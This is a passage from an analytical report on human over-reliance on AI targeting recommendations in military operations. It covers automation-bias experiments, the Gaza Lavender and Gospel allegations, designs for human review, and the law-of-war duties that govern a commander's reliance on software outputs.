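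Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were similar in age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimate from a statistical model that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

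Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure probably overstates aversion to AI advice. The 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected if every easier round with an AI adviser counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9), including rounds where the cadet and the adviser agreed. In that case, a cadet who already had the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected the advice.

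Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent, against 4.6). The "tested" adviser was right no more often than the other, though switching more often would have been sensible if the description were true. A vendor's exaggerated claim about testing could have the same effect on a real staff.

The cadets' training may explain their better results, but the study can't show that it does. The cadets were also better at the task, scoring 77 per cent during practice against 52 per cent for the public, although the difference in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The two surveys were three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

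Kahn and colleagues call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but a cadet filling in a 12-minute survey works under very different conditions from a targeteer near the end of a long shift. None of these experiments tested working targeteers or measured errors of omission.

### Doubt, workload and reliable machines

People defer to an AI most when they are least sure of their own answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) covers 206 trials in which a participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The least confident people adopted the AI's answer 82 per cent of the time, and the most confident did so 36 per cent of the time. Only 27 people took part, but Holbrook and colleagues found the same pattern in their larger groups.

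Deferring to software on hard cases is a good habit if the software handles them better than people do, but often it doesn't. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, the kind on which human judgement was most needed. The AI got 76 of them wrong. When people saw its top two answers, they did much better on the 46 questions it got right, but not meaningfully better on the 76 it got wrong.

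A system's good record can make its reviewers less careful. According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer who has found no errors in 99 folders and has hundreds more waiting will be tempted to skip checking the hundredth. More accurate software can still reduce the total number of errors, but a force can't assume that its reviewers will catch the same share of those that remain.

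### Whether explanations help

Explanations sometimes make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations alone do not reduce over-reliance and can increase it by raising trust.

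Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which explanations that were easy to understand reduced over-reliance. In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. When the maze was easy, people gained little from reading the explanations.

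The two sets of results are compatible if people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves. A reviewer can compare an outline around three lorries with the picture in seconds, but a fluent paragraph about "activity consistent with military storage" takes longer to check and provides a ready-made reason to agree.

Expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made teaching decisions with suggestions from an AI. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the online participants 76 per cent. People without any AI suggestion did better on the same questions. When the AI gave written reasons, the tutors no longer did significantly better than the online participants.

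Explanations can also help people spot a bad answer. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the system was unreliable. Participants who said they relied more on the AI also used its explanations more often, though this correlation was weak (0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence relied on the AI less, but this doesn't show that looking at evidence made them more careful, because people who were already careful may have looked at more evidence.

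### People without AI

Reviewers without AI also make many mistakes. Before the robot gave any advice, Holbrook's participants were wrong in 28 and 35 per cent of rounds, though the researchers had deliberately made the task hard. The public sample in the West Point study got almost half its practice rounds wrong. At Minab, people had classified the compound as military long before Maven existed.

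A fair evaluation therefore compares people alone, software alone and the two together. The combination does not always perform best. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which human-AI teams frequently did worse than the AI alone, because people followed the AI's advice when their own judgement was better. Adding a reviewer reduces errors only if the reviewer knows something the software doesn't, or can tell when the software is wrong.

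### Accounts from the field

In the clearest American example, from Katrina Manson's account, an artillery targeter kept clicking "accept". This is only one case, and it doesn't show that he accepted anything wrong. If nearly every recommendation was correct, he was right to accept nearly all of them. But without the machine's reasons, he was poorly placed to spot a wrong one. Manson told GZERO Media that the speed of the process was eroding the ability to verify and cross-check. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 also said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

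The most serious allegations concern two systems in Israel's war in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings, and Lavender marks people. The Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender in April 2024. Their reporter, Yuval Abraham, spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets, according to Common Dreams. The publications had earlier reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically", according to The Conversation.

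According to Nover in *Israel's lethal AI*, Lavender identified as many as 37,000 potential targets. An excerpt of Abraham's report in Longreads (2024) says that early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had made its choices or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army allegedly allowed this knowing that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

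If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The alleged check, confirming that the person was male, would have caught few of these errors because it reveals a mistake only when the person is a woman. It can't distinguish a fighter from a civilian man who has a similar name or has inherited a fighter's phone.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told The Guardian in 2024 that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), it has also said that computer-driven data is only advisory.

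Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, think the report that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. If so, policy may explain more than automation bias does about why operators accepted its recommendations. An officer who follows an order to accept a list with known errors hasn't been misled by the software, so training that officer to be more sceptical would change little while the order stood.

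### Whether later checks are enough

Defenders of the Israeli military say it uses AI only in the intelligence phase, early in the targeting process. After that, they say, people corroborate the intelligence, plan the attack and try to limit civilian harm, and legal advisers review both the facts and the law. On this account, people can discard the software's mistakes at these later stages, as they would a false tip from an informant.

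Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that such systems do more than assist. Using the reports from Gaza as a case study, they say that AI increasingly takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. In the warehouse example, even the lawyer's review would start from the label "arms depot".

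The experiments give this reply some support, since people often changed even their own recorded answers after hearing a machine's. But they also show that later checks can work, because the cadets usually kept their answers when the evidence was visible. The defenders are right that an early error need not reach the attack. Whether it does depends on how much independent evidence later reviewers have and whether they have the time and authority to reject a target. At Minab, a target passed several reviews although its description had been wrong from the start.

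The two accounts of Gaza may also describe different things, because a military can have a careful written procedure and still allow shortcuts for some targets in the first weeks of a war. It would help to settle the matter to know how many AI nominations reviewers at later stages rejected, and how many they approved that turned out to be wrong, but public accounts don't include either figure.

### Designing a better review

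The most obvious remedy is to have reviewers judge the evidence before they see the software's answer, but this offers limited protection by itself. Participants in the robot and aircraft experiments all committed to an answer before they heard the advice, and many still changed it. However, the step also records the reviewer's independent judgment. If an analyst writes "food store" and changes it to "arms depot" after seeing the detector's label, the system can send the case to a second person. For this to work, the folder must hide both the earlier label and the score until the analyst has answered.

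Stronger versions make people think before they can get advice, for example by imposing a wait or showing the AI's answer only on request. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that, in a task about healthy meals, such measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Busy targeting staff might also dislike these measures and press to have them removed.

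Another approach is to ask reviewers smaller questions without showing them the AI's answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered parts of a problem this way did not show the same signs of over-reliance. For the warehouse, one reviewer could date the newest image and another could describe what is in the yard, without either knowing that software had called the building a depot. This takes more people, and a narrow question can leave out the fact that matters.

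Showing reviewers the evidence against a recommendation is promising but less well tested. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes remedies that make people weigh the evidence themselves from those that explain the system or state its certainty. A folder could list the best reasons to think the warehouse is civilian next to the reasons to think it is a depot. But an empty "against" column, like a search for civilians that finds nothing, may just mean that data is missing.

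Forces can measure how well human review works. One simple measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose a sample shows that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, but reviewers reject only 1 per cent. Even if every rejection is justified, they catch only one error in ten. A high override rate is harder to interpret, because reviewers may be rejecting correct recommendations.

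Supervisors can test reviewers more directly by putting folders they know to be wrong into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airport security has long used a similar test, inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of bags. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites a proposal for "reliance drills", which apply the idea to AI. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their catch rate is 80 per cent, give or take about 11 points. The errors have to resemble real ones, such as an old image or a school labelled as a military site, and supervisors need a reliable way to remove every false folder before it can reach an attack list. No published result shows how well such drills work in targeting.

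The West Point results give some support for training, and *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) recommends practical guidance and training to help people assess AI outputs critically. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI switched more often than those with almost none, which is a reason to test what a short course does. Reviewers would probably learn more from practice on the system's actual mistakes, with feedback, than from a general introduction to AI.

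A right to delay has the least direct evidence of the remedies, though the others depend on it. Researchers have tried delaying an AI's advice, which is different from letting a reviewer postpone a strike. A reviewer who has doubts about the warehouse needs time to get a new picture and assurance that asking for one will not count against her. If the new picture is unlikely to arrive before the decision, a delay may only give her more time to study the old one.

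## When a commander may rely on a recommendation

A reviewer who doubts that the warehouse is a depot can ask for more time, but someone eventually has to decide whether the remaining doubt is small enough to go ahead with the attack. The law of war sets duties for the people who plan and decide on attacks, whatever software they use. Those duties largely determine what these people must find out about a machine's output before acting on it.

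### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The main text is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and applies to wars between states. The table lists its most important provisions for a proposed target.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective |
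| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military |
| 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian |
| 52(3) | In case of doubt, presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes is not in military use |
| 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage |

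Article 52 of Additional Protocol I defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action. Destroying or capturing it must also offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A warehouse qualifies if the enemy stores ammunition there or intends to, but not merely because the enemy did so years ago.

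Article 57 places the duty to verify on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", a phrase wide enough to cover planning staff as well as the commander. How much checking is feasible depends on the time and aircraft available and the danger involved. A commander who cannot check a target is excused from checking it, but still lacks the evidence a check would have provided. The article also states that nothing in it authorises an attack on civilians.

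The presumption for objects protects things "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses and schools, so somebody must first recognise the building as one of these. If the file wrongly lists a school as a barracks, nobody will think to apply the presumption.

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the Protocol, but customary law binds states whatever treaties they have joined. In a talk published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian-law institute, a speaker connected with the Israeli military gave the personal view that customary law requires certain precautions, but said their exact scope is disputed. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write that the United States generally accepts the provisions they discuss as customary law, except for the presumptions in case of doubt. As of 2016, the US Defense Department's manual denied that these presumptions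 were customary, which Schmitt and Schauss consider a mistake. In 2023 the department revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### How much doubt rules out an attack

Read literally, the presumptions forbid an attack if any doubt remains. States have never fought that way, and Schmitt and Schauss conclude that forces may sometimes attack despite some doubt. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol did not settle how much doubt is permissible. Schmitt and Schauss find no opposition to the minimum requirement that an attack rest on more than speculation about the target's status.

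Opinions differ on what is required above that minimum. The British manual gives a person the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that this rule does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. In an expert manual on air and missile warfare, the test is whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold back. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor, borrows standards from US law on police searches, under which a more serious intrusion requires more evidence.

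| Proposed target | Corn's suggested standard |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects normally used for civilian purposes | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in the fighting | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets away from active hostilities | Clear and convincing proof |

The order makes sense, since a mistake about something that looks like a tank rarely kills civilians. But "preponderance" seems too low a standard for attacking people. It normally means more likely than not, and if a force attacked people whenever they were 51 per cent likely to be combatants, up to 49 in 100 of them could be civilians.

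Adil Haque, another legal scholar, argues that a commander needs at least a reasonable belief that a person is a lawful target. The evidence for that belief must clearly outweigh the evidence against it, and must also be reliable enough to support any belief. A score of 0.95 from an untested system might meet the first requirement but would fail the second. Above this minimum, Haque thinks the required certainty should increase with the risk to civilians and decrease with the military disadvantage of wrongly sparing a real target.

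A simple formula shows how such a sliding scale could work. Let p be the probability that the target is military, c the harm done by attacking a civilian by mistake, and m the harm done by sparing a real target. Attacking has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × c is less than p × m, which means:

p > c / (c + m)

If mistakenly attacking a target is five times as bad as mistakenly sparing it, p, the probability that the target is lawful, must exceed 83 per cent. If it is twenty times as bad, p must exceed 95 per cent. No treaty supplies these weights, and Schmitt and Schauss warn against treating their own formulas as mechanical calculations. This formula also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, but it shows why a tank and a house need different confidence thresholds.

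### The reasonable commander and the staff

Lawyers judge a targeting decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same circumstances, acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time. In the Hostage Case of 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway during his retreat, though it convicted him of other crimes. The Soviet pursuit he feared did not come, but the tribunal accepted that he had honestly judged the danger from the facts as they appeared to him.

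In its 1987 commentary on the Protocol, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that commanders rely on information from others and can't be expected to know each target personally, but says that even slight doubt obliges them to ask for more information and, if necessary, order new reconnaissance. This is compatible with the British manual's standard of "substantial doubt", at which a commander must not attack, because the ICRC is describing when a commander must investigate further. Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders.

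The information reasonably available to a commander depends partly on the force's records. A commander has little excuse for not checking the date of an image when it is one click away, but may have a good excuse if finding it would take two days of telephone calls. A force could therefore make its commanders' mistakes look more reasonable by keeping poor records. The duty of constant care discourages this because it covers military operations as a whole, so a staff that chose to discard the image dates can't easily argue later that nobody could have found them.

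### The argument from opacity

In his article for the Lieber Institute, Scott Sullivan connects explanations with these legal duties. He argues that it is difficult to verify a target without knowing what information made it a target and how the software weighed that information. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A commander must verify that a proposed target is a military objective.
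2. Verifying a claim requires access to the grounds for it.
3. An opaque output gives no access to its grounds.
4. Therefore a commander may not rely on an opaque output alone.

The first step follows the treaty, except that the commander need only do what is feasible and the staff can do much of the work.

In the second step, "grounds" can mean either what led the software to its answer or any good evidence that the answer is true. If a patrol looks through the warehouse door and sees artillery shells, it has verified the claim, even though nobody knows why the detector flagged the roof. The legal question is what the building is, so evidence about the building is enough. But if the flag is the only evidence, the commander can examine only how the software reached its answer and its past record.

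The third step is too broad, because staff can often look at the image themselves or change the input to see whether the output changes. It does apply when the commander receives only a dot on a map.

A commander may rely on an unexplained output only if there are other good grounds to think it is right about this target. Opaque software may still be used as one source among several.

The argument is strongest for proportionality. Sullivan quotes Germany's position that military advantage does not allow abstract calculation. A program might estimate that six civilians will die, and investigators could later compare that number with the actual deaths. They would have no such fact for checking the program's judgment that six deaths would be "not excessive". Good test results therefore can't justify relying on that judgment, and the commander has to weigh the harm against the advantage personally.

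### Trusting a tested instrument

A commander may not need an explanation of a target detector's outputs if the detector has a record as good as radar's. A ship's captain trusts radar without knowing how its circuits separate an echo from noise, because long experience has shown when radar works and when it fails.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, defends this view. He imagines an opaque military system that has worked in every test across a huge range and holds back when a target is unclear or civilian harm is likely to be high. He argues that people could reasonably trust such a system, just as they trust other people without seeing into their minds. He also distinguishes trust in performance from moral trust, drawing on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman. For example, a system can be very reliable at hitting vehicles and still take no account of the civilians next to them.

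A commander who relies on a system because of its test record needs that record to be long. If a system makes no mistakes in n independent tests, there is 95 per cent confidence that its true error rate is below 3/n. After 300 tests without a mistake, the rate could still be 1 per cent, or ten errors in 1,000 targets. Reducing that limit to one error in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a mistake. Testers can probably collect that many pictures of tanks, but not that many examples of depots in enemy towns whose use somebody has confirmed.

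Wood also doubts that explanations help people in the field. His 2024 article repeats Cynthia Rudin's example of two almost identical heat maps of the same picture of a dog, one explaining the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". He writes that a short explanation may leave out the feature the system misread, while a long one takes time that soldiers don't have. Explanations may also make a system seem so easy to use that forces assign people who barely know it. In the 2026 article he adds that having no explanation can be more honest, because users then know they have to judge for themselves.

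These objections are weaker when a reviewer has hours to compare an explanation with the picture. The 2024 article also assumes that forces will set their systems to err toward missing real targets rather than flagging civilians. A commander who lowers the detection threshold to get more targets removes that protection.

### Handlers instead of users

Wood proposes that people treat opaque systems as handlers treat combat dogs. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but a handler who has trained with the dog can often predict when it will misbehave. In the 2024 article, he uses his own dog, Buddy, as an example. Wood can distinguish six kinds of Buddy's sniffing, including one for when Buddy knows that food is near. A stranger can't, and telling them that Buddy sniffs faster when there is food wouldn't help much, because they don't know how fast he normally sniffs.

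A system's handlers would take part in its training, learn what data it uses and try to make it fail. In the field, they would decide whether conditions suited the system, stop it if conditions were unsuitable, and answer for the results. Afterwards, they would help find what caused any errors and have a say in retraining.

Wood acknowledges that dogs and software differ. Networked software can repeat one error on many platforms, and an enemy can poison its training data or disrupt it electronically. A dog's mistake often has a local cause, whereas a program's may reveal a general fault. He also worries that soldiers could become too attached to machines, and cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

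The proposal suits a small drone team better than a large targeting staff. A dog handler sees at once when the dog attacks the wrong person, but targeteers seldom learn what a building contained, so long experience may make them more confident without making them more accurate. Maven has far too many users for all of them to help train its models. A vendor's update can also suddenly change a familiar system.

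A more practical arrangement would assign a few named handlers to each model version. They would know how it fails and could veto its use in unfamiliar conditions. The commander would then rely partly on the handlers' judgement of the software, which they could explain even if nobody could explain the software's output.

### Changed conditions and enemy deception

A depot detector relies on a learned link between a building's appearance and its use. That link may not hold in another country, unlike the physical laws radar uses to measure distance and direction. Guards and an earth bank may indicate an ammunition depot in one region, while in another they protect a medical store from thieves and floods.

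Enemies also change conditions on purpose. Article 37 of the Protocol lists camouflage, decoys and misinformation as lawful ruses, so a commander should expect an enemy to exploit whatever the software responds to. Enemies can deceive radar too, and a good operator trusts it less when there are signs of jamming.

A test record therefore supports relying on an output only if the new case resembles the tested ones. As the earlier calibration example showed, results in towns can be much worse than the overall figure. Testers may also have checked too few flags from towns to measure the error rate there precisely. If 10 of 40 were wrong, the true rate could be anywhere between about 14 and 40 per cent.

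A traceable record helps staff compare the new case with the tested ones, because it contains the place and date of each test picture, the model version and any later changes. An explanation can reveal a difference that is not in the record. For example, if the detector flagged a site mainly because of an earth bank, and the town floods every spring, the bank may be a flood defence, and the reviewer has a good reason to discount the flag.

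### Comparison with a human analyst

Commanders already accept conclusions from analysts whose thinking they can't inspect. People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) reports that people comparing four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. It would be unreasonable to require software to explain its outputs more accurately than any person can explain their own conclusions.

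An analyst's main advantage is that the commander can ask them about the evidence. A question such as "Have you seen this building since January?" has an answer that others can check. Analysts can also admit that they don't know the district, call a colleague or point out that the question assumes something false. A language model can answer follow-up questions too, but it may invent the answer, and it can't report what happened on a street unless someone has given it the information.

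An analyst can lose a job or stand trial over a careless claim, which encourages care but doesn't prove that any particular claim is true. Punishing software would achieve nothing, so responsibility has to rest with the people who chose, tested, configured and used it. It would be unfair to hold only the last analyst in the chain responsible if that person had 20 seconds per target and no authority to reject one.

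### Conditions for justified reliance

No treaty lists what counts as adequate grounds for relying on an output, but the arguments above suggest six conditions:

1. The data concern this object and are recent enough that its use is unlikely to have changed.
2. Testers have measured how often this model version's flags are wrong in similar places, and how many of the wrong ones are civilian.
3. Someone has looked for signs of changed conditions, including decoys.
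4. Evidence from outside the system supports any claim that goes beyond what the sensor can show, such as a building's use or a person's role.
5. Somebody who knows the system and the evidence can answer questions, and somebody has the authority to stop the attack.
6. The remaining doubt is low enough, given what a mistake would cost.

A commander can meet all six conditions without an explanation of the output, so the list does not include one. Explanations still help a commander notice when circumstances have changed and decide what other evidence to look for. Traceability is closer to a requirement, because nobody can tell whether the first two conditions hold without knowing the date of the data and the version of the model.

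### A tank, an old record and a telephone

Suppose a detector flags a tank in open desert from drone video that is two minutes old. Testers have checked 1,000 of this version's flags in the same desert and found 980 working tanks, 15 wrecks or decoys and 5 civilian vehicles, so the most likely mistake is wasting a missile on a wreck or decoy. A tank is military by nature, so nobody has to infer its use. An officer can see the turret and gun in the video, check the positions of friendly units and look for civilians nearby. If these checks find no problem, the commander may rely on the flag without knowing how the detector works.

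Suppose a database entry from 2014 describes a building as a barracks. Software ranks the building near the top of the list because barracks matter to the campaign, and nobody has looked at a newer picture. If one military site in ten stops being military each year, as assumed earlier, the chance that this one is still military after 12 years is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28 per cent. Even if the software works perfectly and explains its ranking clearly, it has processed only the old entry, so the commander may not rely on its recommendation.

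A building doesn't move, so the commander often has time to order a new picture and search public maps, which could have revealed the school at Minab. If the case is urgent and cloud hides the site for a week, the commander needs other current evidence, such as military radio signals coming from the building that night.

The third case is a man whose calls and movements resemble those of fighters in an armed group. Suppose a city has 500,000 telephone users, of whom 1,000 are fighters. The software flags 80 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 800 fighters and about 2,500 civilians, so about 24 per cent of the people it flags are fighters. The civilians are likely to include fighters' relatives and doctors, who call the same numbers and travel the same roads. People also make such mistakes without AI. In August 2021, US forces in Kabul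 mistook an aid worker's errands for preparations for an attack, and their drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

An explanation would be especially useful here, because a reviewer who learned that the man's calls to three known fighters produced the flag could ask whether he is their doctor. Associating with fighters does not make someone a lawful target. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss believe that forces may attack any member of an organised armed group at any time, whereas the ICRC limits this to members with a continuous combat function. The label "member" doesn't show the man's role or whether he will be carrying the telephone at the time of the strike.

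Suppose an independent informant also names him as a fighter, and such a report is 20 times as likely for a fighter as for a civilian. The probability that he is a fighter rises to about 86 per cent. If killing a civilian is 20 times as bad as sparing a fighter, the earlier formula requires a probability above 95 per cent to attack. The flag and the report would justify watching him for longer, but not killing him.

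### Responsibility after a wrongful attack

Civilian deaths do not by themselves prove a crime. Under Article 85 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, "wilfully" making civilians the object of an attack is a war crime if it causes death or serious injury. A commander who honestly and reasonably mistook a school for a barracks did not attack civilians wilfully.

A commander who suspected the mistake and attacked anyway is harder to judge. The Protocol does not define "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary extends it to recklessness but not to ordinary negligence. A person is reckless if they recognise that a harmful result is possible and accept it. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted this reading in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which are harder to prove than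 recklessness.

Warnings are important evidence of what a commander knew. Suppose she sees on her screen that the newest picture of the warehouse is ten years old and that an analyst thinks the building is a food store. If she approves the attack without another check, a prosecutor can argue that she knew of the danger and accepted it. A general notice that appears on half of all files would be much weaker evidence. At Minab, senior officers reportedly overrode warnings about old data, but the public doesn't know how specific those warnings were or what else the officers had seen.

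Commanders who rely on faulty intelligence may escape criminal responsibility. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the attack on the Chinese embassy, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. A traceable record could weaken or strengthen this defence by showing which doubts reached the leaders. Missing records generally help the accused, because the prosecution must prove what they knew.

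Command responsibility concerns breaches by subordinates. Under Article 86, superiors may face criminal or disciplinary penalties if they knew of a breach, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Software is not a subordinate in this sense, so a prosecutor would have to identify people who broke the rules, such as reviewers who approved targets without verifying them. Logs could be evidence that the commander should have known. If a weekly report shows that reviewers approved long folders within seconds, the commander has reason to suspect that nobody is checking them. After an alert has listed every file based on a misplaced image, an attack on one of those targets without checking it again is hard to describe as an honest mistake.

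A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". A contract with a software company may settle who pays for faulty data, but it doesn't release the state from its duties towards the victims. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the United States agreed to pay China $28 million for the damage and to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

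A state is responsible only if it has broken a rule, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake after full verification counts as a violation. The outcome may depend on the state's records. If it can produce the image dates, the objections and the reasons for approval, it has evidence that it did everything feasible to verify the target. Without these records, it may be unable to prove this even if its staff did the work properly.

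## What states and alliances require

No treaty specifically requires a state to record how software contributed to the choice of a target, although good records help a state defend itself after a wrongful attack. The closest rules are national policies and political declarations. Most include commitments to transparency or traceability, usually in terms that apply better to building an AI system than to checking a single output.

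### Promises of transparency

The US Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, including that AI should be "traceable". Under this principle, relevant personnel should understand the technology and how developers built it, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The five principles apply to combat and non-combat uses, so they cover Maven. But developers could meet the traceability principle by thoroughly documenting how they trained the depot detector, even if the warehouse's folder had no image date.

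In 2021, NATO made "Explainability and Traceability" one of its six principles for AI. The principle requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", and requires NATO or its members to verify and assess them. NATO recommitted to the principles when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. In an article for the Lieber Institute, Scott Sullivan objects that the revised strategy contains no general or specific goals for explainability.

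Sullivan makes a similar complaint about the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. Those states agree to develop military AI with "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources and documentation. Sullivan says this covers only what goes into a model, not the model itself. That is true of the clause he quotes, but another clause calls for training users to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias.

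In 2024, the British Ministry of Defence issued a directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which is mandatory within the ministry and makes named senior officers responsible for applying it. It builds on principles from 2022 that require the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. This requirement covers a flag on a reviewer's screen as well as the system that produced it, but the word "appropriately" lets the ministry decide how much the reviewer needs to understand.

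About 60 states endorsed a fifth text, the *Blueprint for Action*, at the 2024 summit in Seoul on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Its wording comes closest to requiring that a single output be traceable, since it calls for personnel to be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI.

| Commitment | Legal force | What it mainly covers | Who checks |
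|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle | Department policy | Development and users' understanding | The department |
| NATO principle | Political commitment | Whole systems | NATO and its members |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Development and user training | Each state |
| UK directive | Binding inside the ministry | Systems and, in general terms, outputs | The ministry's own officers |
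| REAIM blueprint | Not binding | Systems and outputs | Each state |

All five are broad enough to include decision support, but they don't specify what a force must record about each output, and they give outsiders no right to inspect the records. A force could endorse all five and still be unable to find every file that depends on a misplaced image.

### Why rules for autonomous weapons leave the software out

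Rules for autonomous weapons are more detailed. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The Pentagon must review the design of such weapons to make sure commanders and operators can exercise judgement over the use of force.

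The directive applies to a weapon's own software when it points out possible targets to the operator. A separate program that highlights the warehouse on an analyst's screen six weeks before the attack is not part of any weapon, so the directive probably doesn't cover it. Yet that program may have more influence on the attack, because everyone who handles the target folder afterwards starts from the program's description of the warehouse.

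This boundary may not last, because once targeting software sends its results straight to a munition, it becomes much harder to argue that the software is not part of the weapon. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion, and was connecting AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had planned for. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the directive "absolutely needs updating", citing adversaries' capabilities and lessons from Iran.

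The United Nations talks have a similar gap. States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva in a group of government experts set up in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group's mandate covers "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". Targeting software falls outside that mandate if a person approves each target, even if the approval takes only a few seconds.

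Blanchard and Bruun note that the group has also mostly avoided treating AI as an essential part of these weapons. That keeps its work from becoming outdated when one technology does, but it leaves little room for problems specific to AI, such as mislabelled training data. Some measures the group has discussed would still suit decision support well, including audit trails, clear chains of command and ways to investigate harmful incidents.

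### Whether Article 36 requires a legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" before adopting it, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy. An autonomous weapon clearly needs a review, but lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends targets needs one.

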